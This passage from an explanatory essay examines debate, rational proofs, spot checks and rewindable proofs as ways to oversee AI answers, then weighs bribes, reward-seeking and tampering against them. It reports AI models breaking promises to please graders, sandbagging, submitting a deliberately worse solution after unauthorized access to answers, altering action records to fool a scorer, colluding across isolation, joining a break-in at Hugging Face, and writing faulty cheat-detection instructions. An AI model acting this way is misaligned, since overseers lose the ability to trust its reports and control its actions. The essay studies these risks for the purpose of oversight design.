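dollars, or about four billionths of a dollar for $n = 10$. Raising this to one cent would take a budget of about $6 million. The derivation doesn't settle whether some other payment could do better. The prover must also know how all 1024 possible cases would turn out, although the verifier tests only one of them.

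The same divide between sampling and polynomials applies to teams of provers. The price list for NEXP relies on a classical cross-examination, which fails if the program that generates the clauses queries an arbitrary oracle, but the version that samples clauses and pays by Brier's rule still works.

### Two provers with opposite answers

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. In the policy example, one prover argues for "yes" and picks a policy, its opponent picks an objection, and the first prover picks a reply. The judge rules on that one reply, and the winner takes the prize. If the true answer is "yes", the first prover can always win, and otherwise its opponent can. Debate is a refereed game in which both sides see every move, so it can decide every problem in PSPACE. *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (2017) credits this result to Chandra and Stockmeyer.

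Like the sampling protocol, debate relativizes because the participants only need to evaluate the formula on true-or-false values. A losing debater forfeits the whole prize, however many variables the formula has. The verifier also doesn't have to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that if a circuit with a million gates can judge the full debate, a verifier can judge a suitably extended debate by inspecting about 23 bits.

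But Chen, Kalai and Xi doubt that debate's assumptions are realistic. Debate assumes that the two AI models are equally capable, that they have a real incentive to oppose each other, and that one of them argues for the truth. Irving and his co-authors themselves acknowledged that debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

Refuting a lie can be much harder when the provers have limited computing power. Beth Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020. Suppose a number is the product of two large primes, and a dishonest prover claims that it is prime. The prover divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both provers can quickly show with a standard test that the number is not prime, but no known method would find a factor in a reasonable time. The opponent knows that the argument contains an error but can't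 say where.

Payment alone doesn't remove this problem. A prover might be offered a dollar for finding a factor of a number or fifty cents for saying "prime". If it can't find a factor, it will say "prime", even if it knows that the number has one.

### Estimating where the error is

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) give the second debater an easier task. It doesn't have to find the error, only to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be wrong. (They released a first version in 2025.)

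At the start of each round, the estimator has assigned a probability to the claim under discussion. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims. The estimator then assigns probabilities to the subclaims. If these contradict its earlier probability in the direction the prover predicted, the prover earns a reward. If they contradict it in the other direction, the prover receives a penalty. The prover then picks a subclaim for the next round. In the last round, the judge's ruling takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

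The estimator can give each of the ten ranges a 1 in 10 chance of containing the error. The prover doesn't know where the error is either, so it will probably pick a sound range, where the estimate is off by only 1/10. If it obfuscates again in the next round, the estimate is off by 1/100, and the prover gains very little.

As in the rational proof with an oracle, the rewards increase as the rounds approach the judge's ruling. An honest prover may lose in the early rounds to an estimator that lies consistently, but the estimator must eventually contradict itself or the judge, and the prover then earns more than it has lost.

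The protocol favors arguments that don't depend on any one detail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument "$\rho$-stable" if, when each subclaim has a small chance of being wrong, the conclusion's chance of being wrong is at most $\rho$ times as large. For example, suppose two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion follows the majority. Overturning it would take errors in a quarter of the favorable studies, so $\rho = 4$. If only 50 out of 99 studies are favorable, a single error overturns the conclusion, and $\rho = 50$. A chain of 50 reasoning steps that must all be right also has $\rho = 50$.

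Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should distrust a conclusion that depends delicately on many uncertain judgements. An honest prover with only unstable arguments may lose the debate even though it is right. They think this limits debate's usefulness but not its safety, because an estimator can still defeat a false argument that is unstable.

The guarantee concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, here the prover, commits to a strategy and the other then chooses its best response. If, on nearly all questions, stable arguments exist and the prover knows the answers to its own subclaims, then its final answer is right on nearly all questions in every such equilibrium. But with $\rho = 4$ and five levels of subclaims, guaranteeing that 95 percent of answers are right requires the conditions to hold on all but about two questions in a million. The bound on the estimator's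 effort also contains a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims per round, which is about a billion for ten subclaims.

An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities. The July 2026 version instead limits how much each subclaim's overall probability may change.

### Honesty on every question

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, improved on this protocol a few months later. In the new debate, the first prover states which of its subclaims are true. The second prover can then win outright by showing that the argument is less stable than the rules require. Otherwise it picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities it can compute from the argument's structure, and the debate moves on to that subclaim.

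Suppose the first prover claims that two-thirds of the studies are favorable when no more than half are. It must have misreported at least a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of those it calls favorable. If the verifier picks one of those at random, it has at least a one in four chance of finding a lie. In general the chance is at least $1/\rho$ at each level, and $\rho^{-d}$ after $d$ levels. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 5$ that is 1 in 1024, so the verifier needs about 4700 runs to catch a lie with 99 percent probability. If each claim rests on 99 subclaims, examining all of them across the five levels would take over nine billion checks.

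In this protocol honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other prover does. The guarantee also holds for every question, whereas prover-estimator debate can fail on a small fraction of questions. Li and colleagues expect training to reach an equilibrium of dominant strategies more easily than one in which the second player's best strategy depends on the first player's.

### Spot checks on a single prover

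Chen, Kalai and Xi don't need a second prover, and they don't assume that anyone is truthful or wants a payment. But they require the computation to be "$\epsilon$-robust", which means that its result stays the same even if someone changes a fraction $\epsilon$ of the judge's rulings.

The prover first lists every question for the judge that comes up in the computation, with the ruling on each. A classical proof can then confirm that the claimed result follows from this list, since that step doesn't involve the judge. If the result is false, robustness implies that more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the listed rulings must be wrong. The verifier therefore picks a few entries at random and asks the judge about them. With $\epsilon = 1/10$, thirty checks have a less than 5 percent chance of missing every wrong ruling.

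The prover must not be able to change the list after it learns which entries the verifier will check. Such changes are hard to prevent when later questions depend on earlier rulings, because the verifier can't tell which questions belong on the list. In one version of the protocol, the prover commits to the list with a cryptographic hash. This version needs a number of checks proportional to $1/\epsilon$ and is sound against provers with limited computing power. A second version is sound even against provers with unlimited power, but with $d$ layers of dependent questions it needs about $d$ times as many checks, and the verifier does more work.

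Chen, Kalai and Xi consider robustness natural because human judgement is error-prone, and they suggest creating it by asking several people the same question. Repeating the question doesn't help with the contract in which every passage has to be right. If five people vote on each of 1000 passages, changing three of the 5000 votes can still reverse the result. With the price list, the verifier would need one ruling on such a contract, but only if the prover knows which passage is bad and wants the dollar.

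They also give a protocol that needs just one question, for oracles that are low-degree polynomials. The verifier can ask such an oracle about a random point outside the true-or-false values, a question no human judge can answer. A database can be extended to such a polynomial, so the protocol suits factual lookups better than judgement.

### Rewinding the prover

Unlike other provers, an AI model may run on a computer that the verifier controls. The verifier can then save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. The second answer can't depend on the first question, so rewinding serves the same purpose as putting two provers in separate rooms. Guan and colleagues call the resulting protocols rewindable interactive proofs.

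Their prover computes an encoded record of the whole computation, including the judge's rulings, but doesn't send it. To read part of the record, the verifier rewinds the prover to the moment when the record was complete and asks for that part. It checks that the record is consistent and then asks the judge about a few random entries, as before.

For a robust computation with $n$ input bits, $m$ output bits and $S$ gates, Guan and colleagues prove the following, leaving aside logarithmic factors:

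- An honest prover always convinces the verifier, and a cheating prover with unlimited computing power succeeds with probability at most 1/3. Repetition makes this as small as desired.
- The verifier asks the judge about $1/\epsilon$ questions and works for about $n + m + 1/\epsilon$ steps, after reading the circuit once beforehand.
- The honest prover's work is proportional to the size of the computation, plus about $1/\epsilon$ steps.

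The guarantee is weaker than ordinary soundness in one respect. It fails if the prover can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A small classifier served as the judge. It received only six pixels of an image at a time and identified the digit correctly for 59.4 percent of random selections. The computation determined whether the classifier named a given digit for a majority of the selections, which numbered from 256 to about 67 million ($2^{26}$).

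The verifier consulted the classifier a median of 74 to 80 times, regardless of the computation's size. The typical robustness was about 0.31, so the chance that 77 random checks would all miss a lie is $0.69^{77}$, less than one in a trillion. For the largest computation, the verifier took 12 percent as long as a direct run, and the prover took about 59 times as long.

These figures confirm the cost estimates but are weak evidence about real oversight. Guan and colleagues used only images for which the computation was robust at the smallest size. They also point out that the verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover, from about as many random selections. The protocol becomes useful when the computation does something more complicated with the rulings, which they haven't tested.

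A company may also want a judge to oversee an AI system without seeing all the confidential information the system has. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) notes that the earlier protocols deal mainly with correctness and cost, and gives a construction that also protects privacy.

### What each protocol assumes

| Protocol | Assumption on the prover | Questions to the judge | Guarantee |
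|---|---|---|---|
| Rational proof for a quantified formula | One prover that maximizes its expected payment and can predict the judge | One evaluation of the formula | The right answer pays most, but a wrong one may cost only $\frac{1}{2}\cdot 8^{-(n-1)}$ dollars |
| Original debate | Two opposed provers with unlimited computing power | One evaluation of the formula | The side with the right answer can always win |
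| Prover-estimator debate | Two opposed provers, the second with somewhat more computing power; stable arguments | One ruling | Right on nearly all questions, in a Stackelberg equilibrium |
| Li and colleagues | Two opposed provers; stable arguments | One ruling per run, with about $\rho^d \log n$ runs | Right on every question with high probability |
| Chen, Kalai and Xi, with cryptography | One prover with limited computing power; a robust computation | About $1/\epsilon$ | Soundness |
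| Guan and colleagues | One prover that the verifier can rewind completely; a robust computation | About $1/\epsilon$ | Soundness, even against unlimited computing power |

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can be more efficient than theirs if the parties can learn about the judge only by asking questions, because finding a false subclaim then takes a number of questions proportional to $\rho^d$. The rational proof and the original debate need only a single evaluation because their provers already know how the judge would rule in every case. Li and colleagues conclude that further progress will require a model of human judgement that is more than a black box.

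## Rational or adversarial: which prover to assume in AI oversight

A company that asks an AI model whether a long contract contains a bad passage has to decide what to assume about the model's incentives. A sound protocol keeps the chance of deception small whatever those incentives are, but the judge may have to read nearly every passage. With a rational proof, the judge rules on at most one passage, but the company is protected only if the model answers so as to maximize its payment. Whether that is enough depends on what else the model could gain from a wrong answer.

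### When a lie pays outside the protocol

Let $B$ be the amount the prover gains outside the protocol if the verifier believes a wrong answer. This gain could be a bribe or, for an AI model, anything the model would give up reward for, such as staying in use or avoiding further training.

Let $\Delta$ be the utility gap under the protocol's original payments, and suppose the verifier multiplies every payment by $M$. The prover then loses at least $M\Delta$ by lying, and it tells the truth if

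$$M\Delta > B.$$

If $B$ is larger, the prover may do best to lie on some questions, and the verifier will believe all of those lies.

In a classical proof with soundness error $s$, a lie succeeds with probability at most $s$, however large $B$ is. A large $B$ may still tempt more provers to lie. If $s$ is one in a million and a successful lie is worth \$5 million, an attempt may be worth up to \$5 on average, so a prover that risks nothing else will probably try, even though it will fail at least 999,999 times in a million.

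| | Sound proof | Rational proof |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies covered | All of them | Those that maximize the expected payment |
| Chance that a lie succeeds | At most $s$, for every $B$ | Up to 1, but a rational prover doesn't lie if $M\Delta > B$ |
| What the verifier must know about the prover | Nothing, or a limit on its computing power | That it wants the payment, can find the best-paid answer and gains less than $M\Delta$ from a lie |
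| Price of more protection | More repetitions | Larger payments |

The requirements in the last row grow at very different rates. If one run of a classical proof catches a lie half the time, 20 runs reduce the chance of deception to less than one in a million. A rational proof needs payments a million times larger to withstand a bribe a million times larger.

### A large gap and a tiny one

With prices of \$1 and \$0.50, $\Delta$ is 1/2. To withstand a bribe of \$100, the verifier has to raise the prices to just over \$200 and \$100, however long the formula is.

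A large enough bribe can get a prover to answer "unsatisfiable" falsely, but no bribe can get an unsatisfiable formula accepted as satisfiable, because the verifier tests the assignment. The price list is therefore sound against any prover for "satisfiable" answers, but for "unsatisfiable" answers it relies on the prover maximizing its payment from the verifier.

When the check can err, the verifier should ignore any answer that fails it. In *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, the low-memory verifier accepts a false certificate with probability up to one-third, and it adopts the prover's answer even when the certificate fails. A prover that falsely answers "satisfiable" can expect up to $M/3 + B$, compared with $M/2$ for the truth, so lying may earn more once $B$ exceeds $M/6$. If the verifier ignored answers that failed the check, the prover would collect $B$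 at most a third of the time, and lying would earn more only if $B$ exceeded $M/2$.

In the counting protocol with 20 variables, a prover who misreports the count by one may lose only about two trillionths of a dollar. The verifier would need a budget of about \$11 billion to outweigh a one-cent bribe for that lie.

The prover loses more money the further its report is from the truth. Suppose the verifier uses the count only to answer a majority question, and someone offers the prover a cent to reverse the answer. To do so, the prover must move its report from the true fraction $p$ to the other side of one half, which costs it about $2M(p-1/2)^2$. With the original budget of two dollars ($M = 1$), this is less than a cent only if $p$ is between about 43 and 57 percent, so the bribe works only when the vote is close.

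A bribe that depends on the size of the lie can corrupt nearly every count. If someone pays the prover $gq$ dollars for reporting the fraction $q$, the prover maximizes $gq - 2M(p-q)^2$, and its best report is

$$q = p + \frac{g}{4M}.$$

With $g$ at 40 cents and $M = 1$, the prover overstates every fraction below 90 percent by 10 percentage points. Under Brier's rule, the penalty grows with the square of the error, so a small error costs the prover almost nothing, while the bribe grows in direct proportion to the error. Any such bribe therefore shifts the report, unless the shift would be less than half an assignment.

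### Reasons to assume a rational prover

A customer cannot change a cloud company's motives, but an AI developer both sets the rewards and trains the prover that responds to them. If training favors whatever earns reward, a model that pursues reward is a natural result.

The developer may also have no sound protocol to fall back on when the answer depends on human judgement. Chen, Kalai and Xi explain that if the result depends on every one of the judge's rulings and the rulings follow no pattern, a verifier must check them all to be sound.

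Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives further reasons to prefer such a prover to some alternatives. It compares a "fitness-seeker", a model that aims to do well in training and evaluation, with a "schemer", whose hidden goal requires control of the world's resources. Developers can often give a fitness-seeker nearly everything it wants without giving up much. They can also redirect it with a few training examples, or perhaps just by describing the new reward. The description works only if the model trusts it, so Redwood Research advises developers to describe rewards honestly.

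But other people can also redirect a model that is so easy to satisfy, because anyone who can offer to satisfy its preferences can create a $B$. The model's aims may also change after training, for example if one copy develops an ambitious goal and the goal spreads to other copies through shared memory.

Redwood Research is most worried about work that only looks good, because a fitness-seeking AI tries to do well only where someone might check. Rational proofs help with this problem on some tasks, but not on tasks such as safety research, for which nobody has a suitable payment rule.

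### Does a model trained on reward want reward?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that selecting for reward doesn't generally produce a model that wants reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, and those were about trash. The robot may later learn what the button does, but training has given it no desire to press the button. Turner adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue it as such.

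In the comments on the essay, Paul Christiano replied that a model with a good understanding of the world will tend to do better by choosing the actions it expects to earn reward than by trying to complete the task, so he expects training to favor reward-seeking over time. Steve Byrnes thought the outcome depends on early experience. If completing the task and earning reward nearly always go together at first, the model may learn to pursue either or both, and a capable model whose goal is to complete the task may then avoid situations that would change that goal. Lukas Finnveden found this less plausible when the two always differ slightly, as they do when people give the scores, because a model that predicts what the person will like can always score a little higher.

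In a later post on his website, TurnTrout, Turner withdrew one of his arguments. He had assumed that a model knows nothing of reward when training begins, so thoughts about reward could not be among the first that training strengthens. Language models have already read about reward by then. He now thinks that reward-seeking is likelier than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. To refute him, a model would have to choose a higher reward over a completed task more than 70 percent of the time, in varied settings, and try to influence the reward signal itself. (His essay covers only one family of training algorithms. The writer gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of them, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*.)

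Part of this dispute need not matter if the verifier uses a rational proof. When the truth always earns the most, a model whose goal is reward and a model whose goal is to tell the truth give the same answers. The danger is a model with some other goal that led to the same answers in training. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) calls the goals that fit the training rewards the "training-compatible goal set" and assumes the agent learns one of them. It proves such an agent is likely to avoid being shut down in new situations where it has that choice.

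Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several aims similar to reward-seeking. One model might want a high reward in the current episode, the stretch of activity that the trainer scores as a unit, and another might want developers to deploy it. The second would give an answer that earned less reward if it expected that answer to make deployment more likely.

A model might also do badly on purpose to protect an aim it has. UK AISI calls this "sandbagging", and gives the example of a model that hides its ability so that its overseers place too few restrictions on its answers. Such a model gives up reward now for a later gain, and $B$ is the value of that gain. A trainer can't simply raise $M$ until the reward outweighs this gain, because larger rewards also make training noisier, and the model may never have learned to want reward.

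### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Watching a model in training can't show which aims it has, because different aims lead to the same behavior there. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what models believed about the program that grades them.

They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The documents described only what the grader and the leadership wanted, so the copies couldn't simply imitate an AI model in the text. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise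 to a supervisor.

| Model | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of o3 | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late version of o3 | 87% | 9% | 78 |
| A perfectly rational prover | 100% | 0% | 100 |

By this measure, the late version was much closer to a rational prover than the early one. This is bad for anyone who relies on the model's promises, but more encouraging for a verifier that can make honesty the more rewarding choice. Even so, the late version still broke its promise in 9 percent of runs where it should have expected to lose reward by doing so.

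Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend on matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, o3 increasingly sided with the grader during training. Its choices changed comparatively little when the documents instead described a conflict between users and the leadership. Changing the beliefs of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, shifted its behavior toward the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 points in a version trained to cheat on tests.

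To check the method, they applied it to models they had deliberately trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified which party each model was trained to please. They didn't just state the grader's preference in the prompt, partly because a model can recognize such a prompt as a test. In one of their examples, a model did so and decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that.

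The results may not apply to finished products or to other kinds of work, because the o3 versions had received no safety training and most of the tasks involved coding, where models get a lot of reinforcement learning. The method also measures only how often the grader's preference wins, not how large a reward it takes to outweigh another aim, which a verifier would need to know to set $M$.

The method also doesn't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that seeks reward to protect another goal. They act alike while a grader has power over them. Once the grader loses that power, the second model has no reason to please it. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* describes a possible case of a model looking past its current reward. Researchers asked a model that had learned to cheat in training to write instructions for a program that detects cheating,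 and it wrote faulty ones. Nobody was going to use the program in that episode, so the sabotage could benefit the model only later. The article calls this weak evidence because the researchers had built the model to cheat.

### The intended payment and the recorded payment

In the theory of rational proofs, the prover can only send messages, and the verifier tosses its coins in private and computes the payment correctly. An AI agent that can run programs may be able to reach the computer that scores it. The recorded payment may then differ from the intended payment, which is what the published rule gives for the agent's answer. A prover that maximizes the intended payment tells the truth, but one that maximizes the recorded payment tells the truth only if it can't get a larger number by other means.

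In the counting protocol, for example, a prover that can change the record can collect the full two dollars whatever it reports.

Larger payments make this problem worse. Suppose tampering adds $T$ to the original payment and costs the prover a fixed amount $K$, in effort or in the risk of getting caught. The verifier then needs

$$\frac{B}{\Delta} < M < \frac{K}{T}.$$

The prover profits from lying if $M$ is below this range and from tampering if $M$ is above it. On an unsatisfiable formula, tampering with the price list can raise the payment from fifty cents to a dollar, so $T$ is 1/2. If $B$ is \$10 and $K$ is \$100, any $M$ between 20 and 200 deters both. For the counting protocol with 20 variables, $M$ must be over five billion to deter the prover from lying for a one-cent bribe. If half of the assignments satisfy the formula, the prover then gains more than \$2 billion by tampering,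 and no realistic penalty would deter it.

Soundness doesn't solve this problem either. It covers every message a prover might send, but a prover that can rewrite the verifier's program can make the verifier accept anything.

Turner distinguishes tampering from "specification gaming", in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected test results into its code. A well-designed rational proof prevents specification gaming, because no wrong answer earns more than the right one under its rule, but it does not prevent tampering. On TurnTrout, he cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a model toward changing its own reward function. The model changed it in only 8 of 33,000 trials, although the function was plainly broken.

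More recent models have been more sensitive to how they are scored. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. The model acted as if it had weighed the recorded score against the risk of getting caught.

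### The agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 of those joined the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined why the agents acted this way in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third is Redwood Research's chief scientist.

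The investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in learning how the scorer worked, and less in stealing answers. Many agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake. They soon found a way to produce the expected answers anyway, but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' data showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. Wherever they gave a reason, they wanted to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

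This behavior fits a prover that maximizes the recorded payment much better than one that maximizes the intended payment. But it doesn't fit a prover that cares only about its own payment. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks to gain information for the others. Some of these volunteers were unlikely to succeed anyway, so they had little to lose by helping, but a purely selfish prover would have had no reason to help at all. The investigators also report that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers". A verifier could not have relied on separate payments, or on keeping these agents apart, to prevent collusion.

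The incident is a single case, and the investigators had six days at OpenAI to study it. They relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, which may not show everything that influenced a decision.

The price list for satisfiability lets a prover earn something honestly even when the formula has no satisfying assignment. By contrast, if a scorer gives credit only for success, an agent with an impossible task can get credit only by deceiving the scorer or tampering with it. Giving credit for a truthful "this can't be done" would at least offer the agent an honest alternative.

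### Choosing an assumption for each task

The verifier can rarely know $B$, but it may be able to estimate the probability $a$ that $B$ exceeds $M\Delta$. Let $H$ be the harm from believing a wrong answer. If a prover lies whenever it would gain by lying, a rational proof leaves an expected harm of about $aH$, and a sound one leaves at most $sH$. Soundness is worth an extra cost of up to roughly $(a-s)H$. If $a$ is one in a hundred and $s$ is negligible, this is \$100 for a mistake that would cost \$10,000, and \$1 million for one that would cost \$100 million.

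The rational assumption is easiest to defend when the reward gap is large, the model can't tamper with the scoring, and it gains nothing from a wrong answer. Searching a supplier's contract for bad passages and stating confidence in answers to factual questions may both meet these conditions. A person can also correct most errors in such work later.

An overseer should assume an adversary when the answer affects the model's own future or powers, for example when the question is whether the model is safe to deploy, whether a program it wrote may run on an important server, or whether another copy of it has misbehaved. Here $B$ could be very large, and one successful lie might give the model control over the payments. If no sound protocol exists for such a question, a payment can't replace one, so the overseer has to limit what depends on the answer, for example by running the program where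 it can do little damage.

The two approaches can also work together. Soundness prevents a prover from proving something false but gives it no reason to prove something true. If the verifier pays for each accepted proof, as in Azar and Micali's first arrangement, a model whose goal is to earn the payment has a reason to cooperate. A model with a different goal can refuse, which leaves the verifier without an answer but doesn't mislead it.

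When the verifier can check evidence for only one of the possible answers, it can choose the question so that this is the answer that would be dangerous if false. Suppose a model reviews a program for security holes. If the verifier pays by the price list, a false "none" is the dangerous answer, and only the payment discourages it. The verifier could instead require a formal proof that the program has no holes of a certain kind, and refuse to run the program without one. A dishonest model could then keep a safe program from running, but couldn't get one with such holes approved. For programs too complicated to prove safe, the price list is still useful for finding holes, as long as nobody treats "none" as proof.

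Combining checks that assume a rational prover with checks that assume an adversarial one in sequence is riskier, because the sequence is sound only if every check is. The rational sumcheck, for example, loses soundness because it replaces a single step with a payment.

Random audits can help the verifier estimate $a$. If it rechecks 3000 randomly chosen answers and finds no lies, it can be about 95 percent confident that the model lies on fewer than one in a thousand questions of that kind. The estimate doesn't carry over to questions with higher stakes, because a model with a large $B$ on one rare question has a strong incentive to answer the ordinary ones truthfully until that question comes up.
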